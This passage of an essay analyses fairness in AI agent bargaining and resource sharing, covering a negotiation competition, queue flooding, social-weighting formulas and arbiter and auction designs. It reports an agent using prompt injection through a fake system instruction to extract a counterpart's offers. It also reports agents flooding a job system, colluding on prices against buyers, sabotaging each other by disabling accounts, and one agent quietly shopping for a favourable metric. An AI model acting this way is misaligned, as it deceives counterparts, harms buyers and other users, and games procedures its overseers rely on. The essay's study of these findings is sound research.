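Warm agents' lower earnings per deal could come from closing small-surplus deals that colder agents would abandon, rather than from bargaining badly. The benefits of warmth are also uncertain, because the analysis adjusts only for dominance and warm prompts may have been better written in other ways.

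GlobeNewswire describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport first and then get as much value as it could from the deal. It did well at both creating and claiming value. A warm manner can therefore help an agent that isn't trying to reach a fair split.

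The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its aims, the importance of each issue and its walk-away limits before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

The agent that claimed the most, "Inject+Voss", used *prompt injection*. It sent its counterpart a fake system instruction to list three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer. An agent that learns the other's final offer can take almost the whole surplus, like a proposer in the ultimatum game who knows the lowest acceptable offer.

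Counterpart agents gave Inject+Voss some of the worst ratings in the competition. These ratings lowered its overall rank, but they would not hurt it in a one-off sale outside a competition. They would matter more in a market where agents can refuse to deal with it again.

### How a job queue became a dilemma

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,500.

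A contest over shares becomes a dilemma when competing for a bigger share uses up part of the resource. In the earlier example of programs A and B, which share 10 units of computing time, each program that floods the queue with requests now uses up c units, because the machine has to process the extra requests. If only one program floods the queue, it gets 70 percent of the time left for jobs. If both or neither do, they share that time equally.

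| Cost per flooding program | Neither floods | Only A floods | Both flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| c = 2 | 5, 5 | 5.6, 2.4 | 3, 3 |
| c = 4 | 5, 5 | 4.2, 1.8 | 1, 1 |

With c = 0, this is the earlier fixed-sum game with urgent requests. With c = 2, each program still does better by flooding, whatever the other does, but when both flood, each gets 3 units instead of 5. The game now meets all four conditions for a social dilemma, as it does for any c between 0 and about 2.86. Above that, flooding wastes so much time that programs no longer gain from it.

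As in the earlier games, a program needs a smaller weight w on the other player's payoff to hold back in the dilemma than in the fixed-sum game. With c = 2, A loses 0.6 units by holding back and B gains 2.6, so a w of about 0.23 is enough.

*Socially-Weighted Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of language-model agents. When an agent chooses an action, it gives a weight of λ to the group's welfare and 1 − λ to its own objective. In a congestion game with n agents, the critical weight is

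λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1),

where β is the severity of congestion, not the β of inequity aversion. We can get the same formula by assuming that an extra unit of demand brings an agent 1 and costs the group β, spread evenly, with welfare measured as the average payoff. Above λ*, the agent no longer gains by asking for more. If β = 1, extra demand only moves value from one agent to another, and λ* is 1 for a group of any size. If β = 2, λ* is 0.89 for ten agents and 0.99 for a hundred. These weights look extreme because λ applies to an average over the whole group. They correspond to w values of only 0.44 and 0.49.

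The job-queue figures don't show how large the loss was, because Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had sent fewer requests. If 117 was the maximum, the flood of requests wasted only the effort of sending and processing them. If the system could have accepted thousands, the flood also wasted most of the capacity the agents were competing for.

Agents built on the same model also tend to act alike, so they may all overload a resource at once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could communicate. The company suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and the model.

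Such agreements can harm outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. The sellers cooperated with each other but gained by taking surplus from buyers, just as the low bidders in Yao and colleagues' game took it from the network operator.

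In another experiment, three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. The agents began to sabotage one another, for example by stopping each other's programs and disabling accounts. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended either with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

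Agents that agree to follow a fair procedure can still compete over its details. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and it wrote in its notes that it should avoid being "seen as metric shopping".

### The user's best deal or a fair one

An agent that haggles for a user could aim for an even split of the surplus or for the best price it can get. One argument for the best price is that the agent is bargaining with its user's money. If it accepts 50 dollars for a bicycle it could have sold for 65, it gives away 15 dollars of the user's money, whereas a player who shares 10 dollars in a dictator game gives away their own. Another argument is that the buyer can refuse a bad price and may have an agent too.

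A selling agent also can't tell what price is fair if it doesn't know the buyer's limit. If it makes concessions to buyers who seem to need them, it rewards those who plead best. One participant in Project Deal told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy who was down on his luck and for whom the item would make all the difference.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe people who adopt agents as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort saved. Someone who delegates to save effort is unlikely to check every deal, so an agent with its own idea of fairness could give away that person's money without them noticing.

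The case for fair splits is strongest when everyone has an agent. If the surplus is fixed, harder bargaining on both sides can't make users richer as a group, and can make them poorer if they pay for it. In Project Deal, using an Opus agent instead of a Haiku agent gained one side about $2.50 per deal at the other side's expense. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the effects nearly cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents.

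Suppose Opus costs a user an extra dollar per deal. A user who upgrades alone gains 1.50 dollars after paying for it, and the other loses 2.50. If both upgrade, each is a dollar worse off than if neither had. Fixed-sum bargaining between agents has then turned into a social dilemma between their users. Users who can't afford the upgrade lose in every deal with someone who can, probably without noticing. If all agents were committed to even splits, nobody would have a reason to pay for a better haggler. (Opus users also completed more deals, however. If those deals added surplus, upgrading would not be a pure waste.)

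A fair-minded agent can't secure a fair split alone. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 1,000 dollars for a trip and the seller would accept 910. If both agents disclose these limits, they can settle at the midpoint, 955. If only the buyer's agent does, the seller's agent can charge 1,000. Unless agents can verify each other's commitment to fairness, bargaining for the user seems the better default.

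A loyal agent can still be honest. It can keep its user's limit private without tricking the other agent into revealing its own. Loyalty also doesn't always mean getting the best price, because some users don't want that. Another participant in Project Deal asked his agent not to haggle, because he was trading with his coworkers and wanted them to think he was nice. An agent should therefore ask its user how hard to bargain.

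### Rules in place of fair-minded agents

A marketplace can also set the split by a rule, which works even if every agent is selfish. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which language-model agents search for offers but an ordinary program, the arbiter, sets the price. The arbiter chooses the midpoint between the seller's lowest acceptable price and either the buyer's spending limit or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. The buyer's limit and the seller's minimum stay private. With a limit of 1,000 dollars, a catalogue price of 1,050 and a seller's minimum of 910, the price is 955, and each side gains 45. This equal split is the Nash bargaining solution for two parties who value money linearly.

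The rule still gives both sides a reason to misstate their limits. If the buyer claims a limit of 920 dollars, the price falls to 915 and the buyer saves 40. If the seller also claims a minimum of 990, there is no deal and the two sides lose the 90-dollar surplus. Cognizant's design doesn't let the seller's language model choose the numbers, but the selling company could still enter a false minimum.

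This loss can arise even when both sides misstate their limits sensibly. Suppose the buyer's and the seller's true limits are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, a buyer with a limit of v claims 2v/3 + 8.3, and a seller with a limit of c claims 2c/3 + 25. They then trade only when the buyer's true limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. If the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would accept 40, they claim 48.3 and 51.7 and miss a deal worth 20.

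Competition between sellers can solve half of this problem. If three sellers would accept 910, 930 and 960 dollars, the marketplace can choose the seller with the lowest amount and pay it the second-lowest, 930. A seller's claim then affects whether it wins the sale but not how much it is paid, so it has no reason to lie. This works only with several sellers who don't collude, but Anthropic's price-setting agents colluded almost at once.

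*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents. In one version, every agent gets the same number of credits, which it can spend only on the shared resource. If the goods can be divided, prices adjust until demand equals supply. The result is envy-free because each agent could have bought what any other agent bought.

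If A and B have equal credits and bid only once for 10 units of computing time, each spends all its credits and gets 5 units. If they can spread their credits over several hours, with 10 units available in each, both may do better than with an equal split. For example, suppose a unit is worth 3 to A in the first hour and 1 in the second, and the reverse for B. Splitting each hour equally gives each of them a value of 20. If A buys all of the first hour and B all of the second, each gets 30. Both can gain by trading time in one hour for time in the other, even though each hour on its own is a fixed-sum split.

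Credits could also prevent flooding. If every request cost one credit, an agent that sent 30 a second would soon run out.

An operator who gives agents equal budgets assumes that they have equal claims. In the earlier example of reservations for 100 and 50 units, the operator could instead give A twice as many credits as B, which would produce the proportional split of 66.7 and 33.3. The operator also has to assign credits to users rather than agents, because otherwise a user could get ten budgets by running ten agents. If two agents with equal budgets want the same indivisible item, they can bid the same amount, and the operator then has to draw lots.

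Under such rules, the agents no longer need to prefer fairness, but the operator still has to decide what counts as fair when it sets the budgets. One company can do this within its own computing system. Two companies whose agents meet in an open market have no common operator, so they must first agree on a marketplace and its rules, though each will prefer rules that favour it.
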